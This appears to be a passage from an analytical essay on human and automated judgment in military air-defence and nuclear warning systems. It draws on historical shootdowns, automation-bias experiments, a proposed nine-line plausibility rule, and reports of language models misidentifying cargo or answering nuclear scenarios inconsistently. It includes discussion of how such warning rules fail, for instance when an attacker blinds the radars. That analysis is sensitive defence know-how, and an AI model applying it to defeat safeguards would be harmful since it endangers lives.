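The inquiry does not support using the shootdown as an example of people rejecting a machine's correct advice, as some writers do. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. But Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to make that decision. The radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. One automatic identification rule active that day labelled targets as assumed enemies, but only if they were above 55,000 feet and flying at more than 1,150 knots.

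Aegis had accurate data that fitted an airliner better than a diving fighter. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on those data alone. But Aegis never identified the aircraft, so the crew had no identification from it to reject. They overlooked or misread its measurements, and one of its displays helped mislead them.

Before the report came out, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* described leaked findings that blamed the operators. This was roughly the official view, since Crowe said the system had performed as designed. But the design was part of the problem, because the large screens in front of Rogers did not show altitude, and the panel that received the military code did not automatically follow the aircraft an operator had selected. The inquiry recommended changes to both.

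### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

The crew of the Vincennes misread accurate data, but the data in Tehran on 8 January 2020 were probably wrong. To retaliate for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani, Iran had fired about 22 ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and it expected the United States to strike back. It put its air defences on the highest alert but kept Tehran's main airport open. About four hours later, a missile unit of the Revolutionary Guard shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off, killing all 176 people on board.

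The most detailed outside account is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which used classified intelligence as well as public evidence. Canada lost 55 citizens and blames the Iranian state, so it is not neutral, but it accepts much of Iran's account of the operator's mistake. The unit's direction system was about 105 degrees out of alignment. An airliner approaching from the south-east as it climbed away from the airport therefore seemed to be coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq. An Iranian general said the air defence network had warned of incoming cruise missiles several times that night, and the operator apparently took the airliner for one of them.

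According to Iran's timeline, the operator detected the aircraft at 06:13:56 and tried to report it to his coordination centre 23 seconds later, but the message did not get through. He waited another 20 seconds and fired without the centre's approval, which the rules required. The general blamed the communications failure on either jamming or an overloaded network. Canadian investigators found no evidence of jamming and thought an overload more plausible. They could not confirm that the operator had tried to call.

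There was plenty of evidence against an attack, but the operator did not have it. According to OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran Military Shot Down Plane After Chain of Errors*, Iran's investigators found that the airliner's transponder was working and that it had done nothing unusual. The military had cleared its departure. *Command and Control Failures*, a later part of the Canadian analysis, notes that, by Iran's own account, its civil–military coordination centre had access to radar data and flight information for the airliner. Nobody has explained why that information did not reach the operator.

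Earlier flights may have given the operator another clue. Nine had left the airport that night before the Ukrainian flight, four of them after Iran says the unit moved and lost its alignment. If the unit was tracking those four, they too should have seemed to come from the direction of Iraq, and the operator would have had reason to suspect the equipment when no missiles hit anything. Iran says the unit was on standby until five minutes before the Ukrainian flight took off. The Canadian investigators doubt this because the threat level was so high, and they think the unit's commanders missed several chances to notice the error.

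### Korean Air Lines 007 and the Tonkin Gulf

Both of those crews had little time, but people have made similar mistakes when they had hours. On 1 September 1983 a Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet air defences tracked it for roughly two hours before a fighter shot it down, killing 269 people. The Soviet operators were expecting an American spy plane rather than an attack. Chatham House reports that an American RC-135 had been waiting nearby to observe a Soviet missile test. The two aircraft crossed paths on the radar, and the system lost the RC-135 and picked up the airliner. Both types had four engines under the wings, so counting engines would not have distinguished them. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, which a spy plane would have had little reason to show, but his report caused no concern on the ground.

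North Vietnamese boats attacked the American destroyer USS Maddox in the Gulf of Tonkin on 2 August 1964. Two nights later, in bad weather, the Maddox and another destroyer reported a second attack, with many torpedoes. Within hours the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, warned his superiors that "overeager" sonar operators and freak weather effects on radar might account for many of the reports. An American pilot overhead had seen no boats. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night, and Congress soon authorised him to use force in South-East Asia. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, later concluded that the second attack never happened.

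The people interpreting the radar and sonar had been under attack two days earlier and expected another attack. This expectation was a shared source of error in both readings, so the agreement between the two was weaker evidence than it seemed, even though radar and sonar work on different physical principles. Comparing the equipment would not have revealed the problem.

### Counting the expectation twice

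Operators are right to find an alarm more believable when an attack is more likely, as the earlier arithmetic showed. They make an error when they let the same expectation also affect what they see in the evidence.

Suppose a captain reasonably puts the chance that an aircraft is attacking at 20%, and an attacker is ten times as likely to dive as an airliner. An accurate report of a dive should raise the chance of an attack to about 71%. But if the operator is so sure of an attack that he would report a dive whether or not the aircraft was diving, his report adds nothing and the chance is still 20%, even though the captain hears the same words. If three colleagues repeat the report because they heard the operator shouting, the captain may mistake it for four independent reports.

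Software has an advantage here because fear did not affect how Aegis measured the airliner's altitude. In Tehran this would not have been enough, because a program that used the unit's bearings would also have placed the airliner in the direction of Iraq. Whether a simple coded check would have helped depends on which data it used.

| Case | Time for the decision | Check that would probably have prevented the error | Check that would not have |
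|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Under 4 minutes for the captain | Require a descent or a military code in Aegis's own data before firing | Fire only if the aircraft ignores warnings |
| Ukraine International 752 | 43 seconds from detection to firing | Lock the launcher until the centre sends its approval | Fire only on targets from the expected direction |
| Korean Air Lines 007 | Roughly two hours | Identify an aircraft afresh after its radar track crosses another | Fire only on aircraft inside Soviet airspace |
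| Tonkin Gulf | Hours | Require a confirmed sighting or physical evidence | Require radar and sonar to agree |

The successful checks would also have caused misses. Iranian military aircraft sometimes used civilian codes and airline routes, so an attacker could have passed the Vincennes check by climbing like an airliner. An enemy that jammed Iran's communications could have kept the launcher in Tehran locked during a real attack. Iran already required approval to fire, but the operator fired without it. Building that rule into the launcher would have prevented him from breaking it, even when the rule was wrong.

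### Which cases people remember

Comparing these shootdowns with the nuclear alarms cannot show how often people get such decisions right, because the outcome determined which cases became famous. People remember a rejected false nuclear alarm as a near miss, but if someone had accepted one and started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to investigate. The airliner cases are biased in the opposite direction, since a shootdown leads to investigations and a correct decision not to fire usually leaves no record.

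The shootdowns establish that trained people can misread good data when they expect an attack, but not how often they do. Estimating that would also require counting the many times operators did not fire. More than a thousand commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf in 1988, and American ships shot down one. In Tehran, nine airliners left safely before the Ukrainian one was shot down. NORAD's duty officers held thousands of routine conferences about signals that came to nothing. These conferences are a better guide to ordinary human performance than the Petrov or Vincennes cases, though only for false alarms, not missed attacks.

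Defenders of human judgment can reply that a warship's crew is a poor model for a nuclear warning centre. Rogers had under four minutes, was fighting gunboats at the same time and relied on one chain of advisers. In 1980 officers at SAC and the Pentagon could check NORAD's reports against separate sensor feeds, and no duty officer could order a launch. Air attacks on ships were also common during the war in the Gulf, so believing in one was more reasonable than believing in a peacetime nuclear strike.

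The first two differences are reasons to give people time and separate sources of data. Higher rank is a less reliable safeguard. Johnson had hours, a warning from the commander on the scene and the whole American government to consult, and he still acted on a false report. If Gates's story is accurate, Brzezinski nearly did the same. In a nuclear crisis, much of the difference in expectations would also disappear, because officers in a warning centre would have as much reason to expect an attack as the crew of the Vincennes did.

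## Automation bias and algorithm aversion among military operators

The crew of the Vincennes had to work out for themselves what the radar had detected. Systems with more automation display a conclusion, such as "missile", and leave the operator to accept or reject it. The operator can make two opposite errors. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on its lack of an alert, when the available evidence shows the machine is wrong. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Both terms also apply to systems simpler than artificial intelligence. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014), in an early paper on algorithm aversion, counted any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule as an algorithm. By that definition, an officer who wrongly overrides a simple coded check also shows algorithm aversion.

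Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by firing at an airliner that a computer has labelled a missile. In a warning centre, this means accepting a false alarm. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine has raised no alarm, so a warning centre would miss a real attack. Algorithm aversion can cause either mistake. An officer who distrusts the software may dismiss a real attack it has reported, or accept a false alarm it has correctly rejected.

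### Why a reliable machine is hard to correct

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found significantly more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues call this a paradox and attribute it to human factors and training, though part of the effect is arithmetic.

Suppose an officer answers a yes-or-no question correctly 95% of the time, and her errors are independent of the machine's. When they disagree, she is right about 68% of the time if the machine is 90% accurate, but only about 2% of the time if it is 99.9% accurate. In the second case, she would make the fewest mistakes by always deferring to the machine, but she would then catch none of its errors.

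*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants, so deferring to a machine with a good record would not count. Deferring is sensible for most decisions, but it is a poor policy when acting on a wrong answer would be catastrophic, because even a 2% chance that the machine is wrong may be too high. To catch the rare error, an officer needs evidence strong enough to outweigh the machine's record, such as a working radar that detects nothing.

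Operators of automated systems also become less attentive. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot air defence system for more than 35 years, quotes a general who described the operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that long periods of success make operators skip checks, and that people who rarely control a system by hand are slower to notice a fault and step in.

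### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft of many kinds, where objects are much easier to misidentify. Hawley's early studies supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army believed Patriot had done well against Iraqi Scud missiles, it came to rely on automatic mode anyway. It also gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people.

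American Patriot units engaged eleven targets during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were allied aircraft.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and so threatens the battery itself. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the classification was based on an object's flight profile and whether it answered an electronic challenge to identify itself. The criteria were very broad because they drew on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. It did not answer the challenge because its transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit.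 All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on identifying false alarms. They fired on the Tornado, killing both men aboard. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

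US Central Command's investigation, described in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted both the rules and the classification criteria among eight contributory factors. It said the criteria should have reflected the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado was the only target that American crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the campaign.

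After this shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left Patriot in automatic mode. Radar interference later caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired without anyone deciding that it should. The interceptor's seeker found no missile and steered towards a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the shot in flight, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight. The human safeguard failed because the director did not know, or did not remember, what the order would do.

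The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties during the campaign, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot's two errors amounted to about one in 20,000 flights but 18% of American engagements. The same base-rate problem makes most peacetime missile alarms false. The panel judged that largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack, but it recommended more operator control in conditions like those in Iraq.

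### Whose bias was it?

The Patriot cases are standard examples of automation bias. Hawley (2007) uses the term for them in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, but warns against blaming the operators too much. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but this information was never included in crew training. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that earlier exercises had exposed the system's weak identification of aircraft, and recommended operating it manually.

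The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little evidence that the computer was wrong, and they had been trained to believe it. When an organisation's procedures require people to trust a machine more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues place the fault with senior decisions rather than an individual operator's bias. By that test, the shootdown is weak evidence of how readily people defer when left to themselves, and better evidence that an organisation can put a person in charge of the firing decision without giving that person the means to make it. Hawley calls a system with a badly trained crew "de facto" fully automated.

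After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, went to the other extreme and barred them from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for crews to get that authorisation. The restriction did no visible damage because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop. In another campaign, the same rule might have led crews to miss real missiles rather than shoot down friendly aircraft.

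### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested how readily individual cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, would defer to wrong advice. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from an earlier nine-country survey, all aged 25 or under and with some university education.

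Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the aircraft clearly. After answering, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst, except in some rounds, and could change their minds. The experimenters described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and they randomly varied whether the advice was right.

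Kahn and colleagues measured the two errors using AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
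| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The fourth row gives the more useful figures, which come from a statistical model of only the rounds in which the AI gave wrong advice. By either measure, the cadets made the error less than half as often as the public.

The public scored 52% in practice, close to what guessing would produce on a two-way choice. People who are guessing have little reason to prefer their own answer to an AI's, so some of what the study counts as bias may have been reasonable. However, the gap between the groups remained when the analysis controlled for practice scores, and those scores did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice.

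The algorithm aversion result is much less informative than it looks. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and they conclude that the cadets were no less averse than the public. But the cadets' 516 trials make up nearly all the easier rounds in which they received AI advice, so they must include many where the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no answer to change.

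The AI was right in about half the trials, or roughly 258 for the cadets, and they changed their answer in about 29 of these. If they were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, they began with a wrong answer in only about 59 of the 258, so they accepted the AI's correction about half the time. The same calculation for the public gives about one time in five. The test rounds were harder than practice, so the true figure for the cadets is probably lower, but they may still have been better than the public at accepting right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice.

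The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a person. That description made almost no difference to young members of the public.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the cadets' advantage, though they say they cannot prove it. The groups differed in other ways. The cadets were mostly men, more of them had studied science or engineering, and they were all at one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The public also took the test in 2022, before AI chatbots came into wide use. The cadets were students rather than watch officers, and no one's life or career depended on the answers.

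Two features of the experiment's design matter particularly for warning systems. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the Patriot crew saw the computer's classification first. The experiment could also detect only errors of commission, because participants had no second chance to answer in rounds without advice and so could not make the mistake of relying on the absence of advice.

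### What other experiments found

The nine-country study behind the public sample is now mainly of historical interest. Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults and measured how often they changed their answers. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for those with the least AI background, 25% in the middle of the range and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion among novices, overconfidence among people who know a little and better calibration among the knowledgeable. However, changing an answer is not necessarily an error, and few participants were near the top of the scale, with only 25 answering both of the study's questions about AI correctly.

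Practice scores had a similar effect. People who had identified no aircraft correctly in practice changed their answers in response to AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Confident operators are less likely to be swayed by AI advice, whether it is right or wrong.

Newer work with military personnel has found aversion to be the bigger problem. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of an AI system for military targeting. According to its abstract, as reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion. That reduction may be useful when the AI is right, but simplistic or mentally demanding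 explanations can increase misplaced trust, according to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues. The review found that the most effective designs made people verify the output independently.

A third possibility is that operators ignore the machine. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 Australian officer trainees played the gunner of a remote weapon. Each watched twelve short clips of a stranger approaching friendly troops and decided whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those from image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes. With 81 people, the experiment could have missed a small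 effect, but it offers no sign that trainees automatically defer to a machine when they can see the target themselves.

### What a person adds to a warning system

An officer in a missile warning centre can't see the target and knows about it only through sensors and computers, so the Australian result offers limited reassurance. Her position is closer to that of the Patriot crew, who had a symbol on a screen and a minute to decide. But a mistaken nuclear response would do far more harm than any strike in the Israeli study, where aversion was greater when the stakes were higher. The experiments do not establish whether automation bias or algorithm aversion would have the stronger effect on her.

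An officer who confirms every alarm or rejects every alarm is useless as a check. In the earlier crisis example, an alarm leaves a 91% chance of attack. Suppose an officer with separate evidence confirms 95% of real alarms and 20% of false ones. Her confirmation has a likelihood ratio of nearly 5 and raises the chance to about 98%. If she confirms whatever the machine reports, the chance stays at 91%, but commanders who believe she has checked will treat it as 98%. A leader who wanted 95% certainty before acting would wrongly think the threshold had been met. If she rejects every alarm, her rejection also leaves the chance at 91%, and she will reject the alarm when the attack is real.

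The officers at SAC and the Pentagon in 1979 and 1980 had separate evidence from direct sensor feeds, and they had practice because they routinely rejected signals during their shifts. Better software would remove many of those signals before anyone saw them, which would save work but give officers less experience with machine errors. It would also make errors of omission more likely. If a program discards signals of a real attack, someone has to notice the attack without an alarm, and none of these experiments tested whether people can.

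Based on the order of events at West Point, one remedy could be for an officer to assess the sensor data before seeing the computer's conclusion, if there is time. Hawley recommends long, hands-on training with difficult cases and teaching crews when the system tends to fail. Petrov had that kind of knowledge because he had helped debug the software. But Hawley is no longer sure what training would be adequate for supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to do it reliably.

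## The case for coded plausibility checks

Instead of relying on a well-trained supervisor, a military can decide in advance what would make a warning implausible and have software test every warning against those criteria. The software can block irreversible steps until a warning passes these checks, while bomber crews still start their engines on weaker evidence. It need not decide whether to fire.

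### Seven kinds of check

A check on physical limits rejects reports of things missiles cannot do. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles as already landed, although it had shown none in flight. Such missiles take about thirty minutes to arrive, so a program could have discarded the report at once.

A persistence check ignores a report until it has lasted for a set time. The 2,020 missiles on SAC's display on 28 May 1980 vanished after six seconds, and a 30-second requirement would have filtered them out.

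Corroboration requires different kinds of sensor to agree, and it depends on timing. According to Hart and Goldwater, radars first detect submarine-launched missiles within minutes of launch, and intercontinental missiles several minutes later. A program that uses this timetable can count a lack of radar detections as evidence of a false alarm only once the missiles should be in view.

A program can also test whether a report fits any attack an enemy might plan. The radar alarm of October 1979 predicted an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon, where there was nothing to destroy. Petrov's rule about five missiles is a riskier check of this kind, because a real attack can begin with a few launches.

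Authentication establishes who sent a message. The sender's equipment computes a digital signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver's equipment rejects any message whose signature does not match. An intruder on the line could not forge a signature without the key, but a signature does not protect against a fault in the sender's own equipment. The faulty chip of June 1980 was in the device that assembled NORAD's messages, so the device could have sent false totals with valid signatures.

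Engineers can label every simulated message and program live displays to reject any message that carries the label. This works only if the equipment attaches the label correctly. In March 1980, an operator set a switch wrongly and simulated data went out as genuine. NORAD's later test site gave better protection because it was electrically and physically separate from Cheyenne Mountain and did not rely on a label.

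An enforced delay is a waiting period during which nobody can order a response. It helps only if new evidence can arrive in the meantime. When the Soviet Union fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in March 1980, American officers needed a conference of about five minutes to establish that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

### One rule made from all seven

The rule below combines the seven checks. REJECT and WAIT both block an irreversible response, and the rule runs again ten seconds later. ACCEPT only allows people to consider a response. The times are illustrative.

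```
Every 10 seconds, for each reported attack:

1. IF the message has no valid signature, REJECT.
2. IF the message carries a test label, REJECT.
3. Delete any missile that breaks a physical limit.
   IF none remain, REJECT.
4. IF the report has lasted less than 30 seconds, WAIT.
5. IF the satellites have detected no launch:
       REJECT if they are working, otherwise WAIT.
6. IF the radars have detected no missiles:
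       REJECT if they are working and the missiles
       should be in view, otherwise WAIT.
7. IF no missile could land near a target, REJECT.
8. IF the radars confirmed the missiles less than
   3 minutes ago, WAIT.
9. Otherwise, ACCEPT.
```

If SAC had run this rule on 3 June 1980, when its display showed 2 submarine missiles and then 200, the rule would have reached line 5 after 30 seconds. The message would have had a valid signature and no test label, and it gave only missile totals, so line 3 would have had no movement to examine. The satellites, which fed SAC directly, were working and had detected no launch, so the rule would have rejected the alarm more than a minute before the duty officer sent crews to start their engines.

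Suppose several hundred real missiles are launched on a 30-minute flight and come into radar view after 15 minutes. The satellites detect them in the first minute, and the report soon passes the first five lines. Line 6 holds it until the radars confirm the missiles at minute 15. The report then passes line 7 because some of the missiles are heading for missile bases, and line 8 holds it for three more minutes. The rule accepts the attack at minute 18, 12 minutes before the missiles land.

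| Signal | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov's five launches, 1983 | Radars detect nothing when the missiles should be in view | Rejected after about 15 minutes |
| Soviet exercise, March 1980 | Both kinds of sensor confirm real missiles | Rejected only if their landing area becomes clear during the delay |
| Real submarine attack, 10-minute flight, in radar view at minute 4 | Passes every line | Accepted at minute 7 |
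| Real attack that first blinds the radars | Line 6 never clears | Not accepted before impact |

The rule would have reached Petrov's conclusion without relying on his knowledge of the software, but about ten minutes later. It does less well on the exercise. Three minutes might have been too short to establish where the missiles would land. A six-minute delay would have been safer, but the rule would then accept the submarine attack only as the missiles landed. No setting of line 8 handles both the exercise and the submarine attack well. Even with the three-minute delay, the submarine attack leaves a president three minutes, the bottom of the range Brzezinski expected to have for ordering retaliation.

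Blinded radars pose a similar dilemma. A designer could have line 6 treat a sudden loss of the radars as confirmation, but the rule would then accept a false satellite report that coincided with an ordinary radar failure. With a coded rule, someone still has to choose between false alarms and misses, but must do so before an alarm occurs.

### Five premises

The argument that such a rule is more dependable than a duty officer rests on five premises:

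1. A coded check gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same input.
2. It does not tire, and it has no superior to fear.
3. Nobody can rush it.
4. Engineers can inspect and test it before anyone relies on it.
5. Its authors foresaw the kinds of signal it will meet.

The Soviet designers who were proud of leaving assessment to Oko's computers had reason to value the first three, but their system failed on the last because reflected sunlight passed every test they had written.

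Even the claim about consistency has exceptions, because software does not tire but can still perform worse the longer it runs. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, describes the Iraqi Scud that hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery failed to intercept it because a timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. The response to an identical missile could therefore depend on when the crew had last restarted the computer. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long.

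A consistent check also repeats its mistakes. Oko would probably have misread the same reflection each time the sun, clouds and satellite lined up, whereas different officers might have judged it differently. An adversary who learns a rule can exploit this consistency.

Coded checks have an advantage over tired people. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors, and accident investigators found the watchstanders on its bridge "acutely fatigued". It is harder to guarantee that fear won't affect the checks, because the people who write the software also have superiors. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, wanted its display to show whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. He had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, and he told Ding that he ended up "literally screaming at my boss"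 about the indicator. Aegis went to sea without it, and on the Vincennes several people believed that a climbing airliner was descending.

### How haste returns

A program will not skip a line under pressure from a general, but people choose its thresholds and can change them. The site commander on the American short-range warning network may already relax its two-action rule in a crisis, and someone with similar authority over the composite rule could cut the delay in line 8 from three minutes to zero.

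Lowering a threshold in a crisis can be reasonable, because a real attack is then more likely. But it is dangerous for a frightened commander to pick the new value on the spot. Designers could write and test a crisis setting in peacetime, so that the commander could only choose between two known rules. The commander would still decide when to use the crisis setting.

A crew can also switch to a mode without the safeguards because the normal mode is confusing, even when nobody is panicking. About an hour before the McCain's collision, the ship's commander had put the navigation system into backup mode, which removed built-in protections and let several stations take control of the steering. Ding reports that the commander had become used to this mode, partly because he could not understand some of the automated functions during sea trials.

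Overrides also make a check optional. In Tehran the operator needed his coordination centre's approval to fire, but the launcher could fire without it. Similarly, an enforced delay won't stop a hasty leader who can shorten it as easily as order the response, for example by using the same key for both.

Coded checks can also be rushed. NORAD's software trap of June 1980 was at most three days old when it failed to catch the fault it was written for. Updates are now much easier to send, so a check that engineers tested thoroughly last year may have been changed since. *The DoDs Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* describes how the US Navy updated Aegis combat software at sea in 2024, and notes that rapid updates make it more important to test quickly.

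### How software development introduces errors

Engineers can read the nine lines above and test them on thousands of simulated attacks, but finding and correcting the errors depends on how the organisation buys and builds its software. Ding argues that the usual American method, known as "waterfall", has made accidents more likely. Officials finalise the requirements first, contractors then design and write the program, and its users have little say until the final tests, when changes are expensive. According to a study of military aviation mishaps that he cites, 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made in the first, conceptual stage.

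Aegis is one of Ding's main examples. According to Jaffe, RCA sent the Navy a requirements document, and the Navy followed up with a single meeting of a few hours. Ding also describes tests in which threats came only from a predictable area, and aircraft leaving that area gave away the start of an exercise. Crews could roughly predict what was coming and when, so a good score meant less than it seemed to.

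He also reports an explanation for the Vincennes shootdown that competes with scenario fulfilment. Aegis may have automatically given the Iranian airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, which really was descending. Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, who reconstructed this sequence, blamed the way the system presented information. If she is right, some of what the Navy's inquiry attributed to the crew's expectations began with an automatic change of track numbers that nobody on board noticed.

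Testing a check beforehand doesn't prevent failures if the organisation accepts the ones it finds. The Army did this when it fielded Patriot without fixing misclassifications that tests had revealed.

Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD's warning computer system, conceived in 1968, came into use only in 1979, and that a typical upgrade took five to seven years. In that time, new weapons often changed how commanders meant to use the system. The military bought warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers. When officials saw an urgent need, they approved a separate test site for NORAD in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18 months. An Air Force audit of more than 400 circuits, with over 3,000 wires, led to corrections in both the wiring and its documentation.

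Ding prefers an iterative method, in which users try early versions and programmers revise them repeatedly. He cites the success of Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit whose planning tool scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, programmers working with its users made several fixes within 12 hours.

This is weaker evidence for warning systems than for scheduling. Ding picked three accidents and one success, so we can't tell from his cases how often each method leads to failure. He grants that the Kabul operation was a single mission where a software failure would have had milder consequences, and that continuous updating without fixed requirements may not suit nuclear command. A warning rule needs early criticism from duty officers, as he recommends, but it also has to stay unchanged long enough for people to test it. Slower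 changes may leave a known error, like the one at Dhahran, in place for longer.

### Learned models as judges of warnings

Unlike the fixed rules discussed so far, which people wrote, a learned classifier gets its rule from examples. Engineers give it many recordings of launches and harmless events, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the classifier's answers match the correct ones. After training, it can be as consistent as a fixed rule and as unaffected by time pressure, but an auditor can't check it by reading those numbers the way they could read nine lines of code. A language model is even harder to check, because it usually chooses its words partly at random and can give different answers to the same question.

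Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) notes that warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could change how they process, verify and present information. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI integration has begun without the safety frameworks to manage it. In the 1980 alarms, officers at SAC could telephone NORAD and ask what its sensors had detected. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that such a call might not resolve the doubt if an AI system had produced the display and NORAD did not know how.

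A language model's error has already come close to causing a military confrontation. According to a CNN story carried in nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), an American intelligence report in the spring of 2026 stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air by the time officials looked more closely at the report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

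The largest body of evidence on consistency comes from Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026). *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* tested eight language models on a range of nuclear policy scenarios, with each question asked five times. In the scenarios about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

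| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

The experimenters used a setting that allows random variation in a model's answers, and an engineer could turn most of that variation off. The model would then repeat its answer, but that answer might still be poor. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models, yet it chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers. The scenarios asked for policy choices with no correct answer, and no human experts answered them for comparison. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the models' consistency but does not measure how well they would judge a warning.

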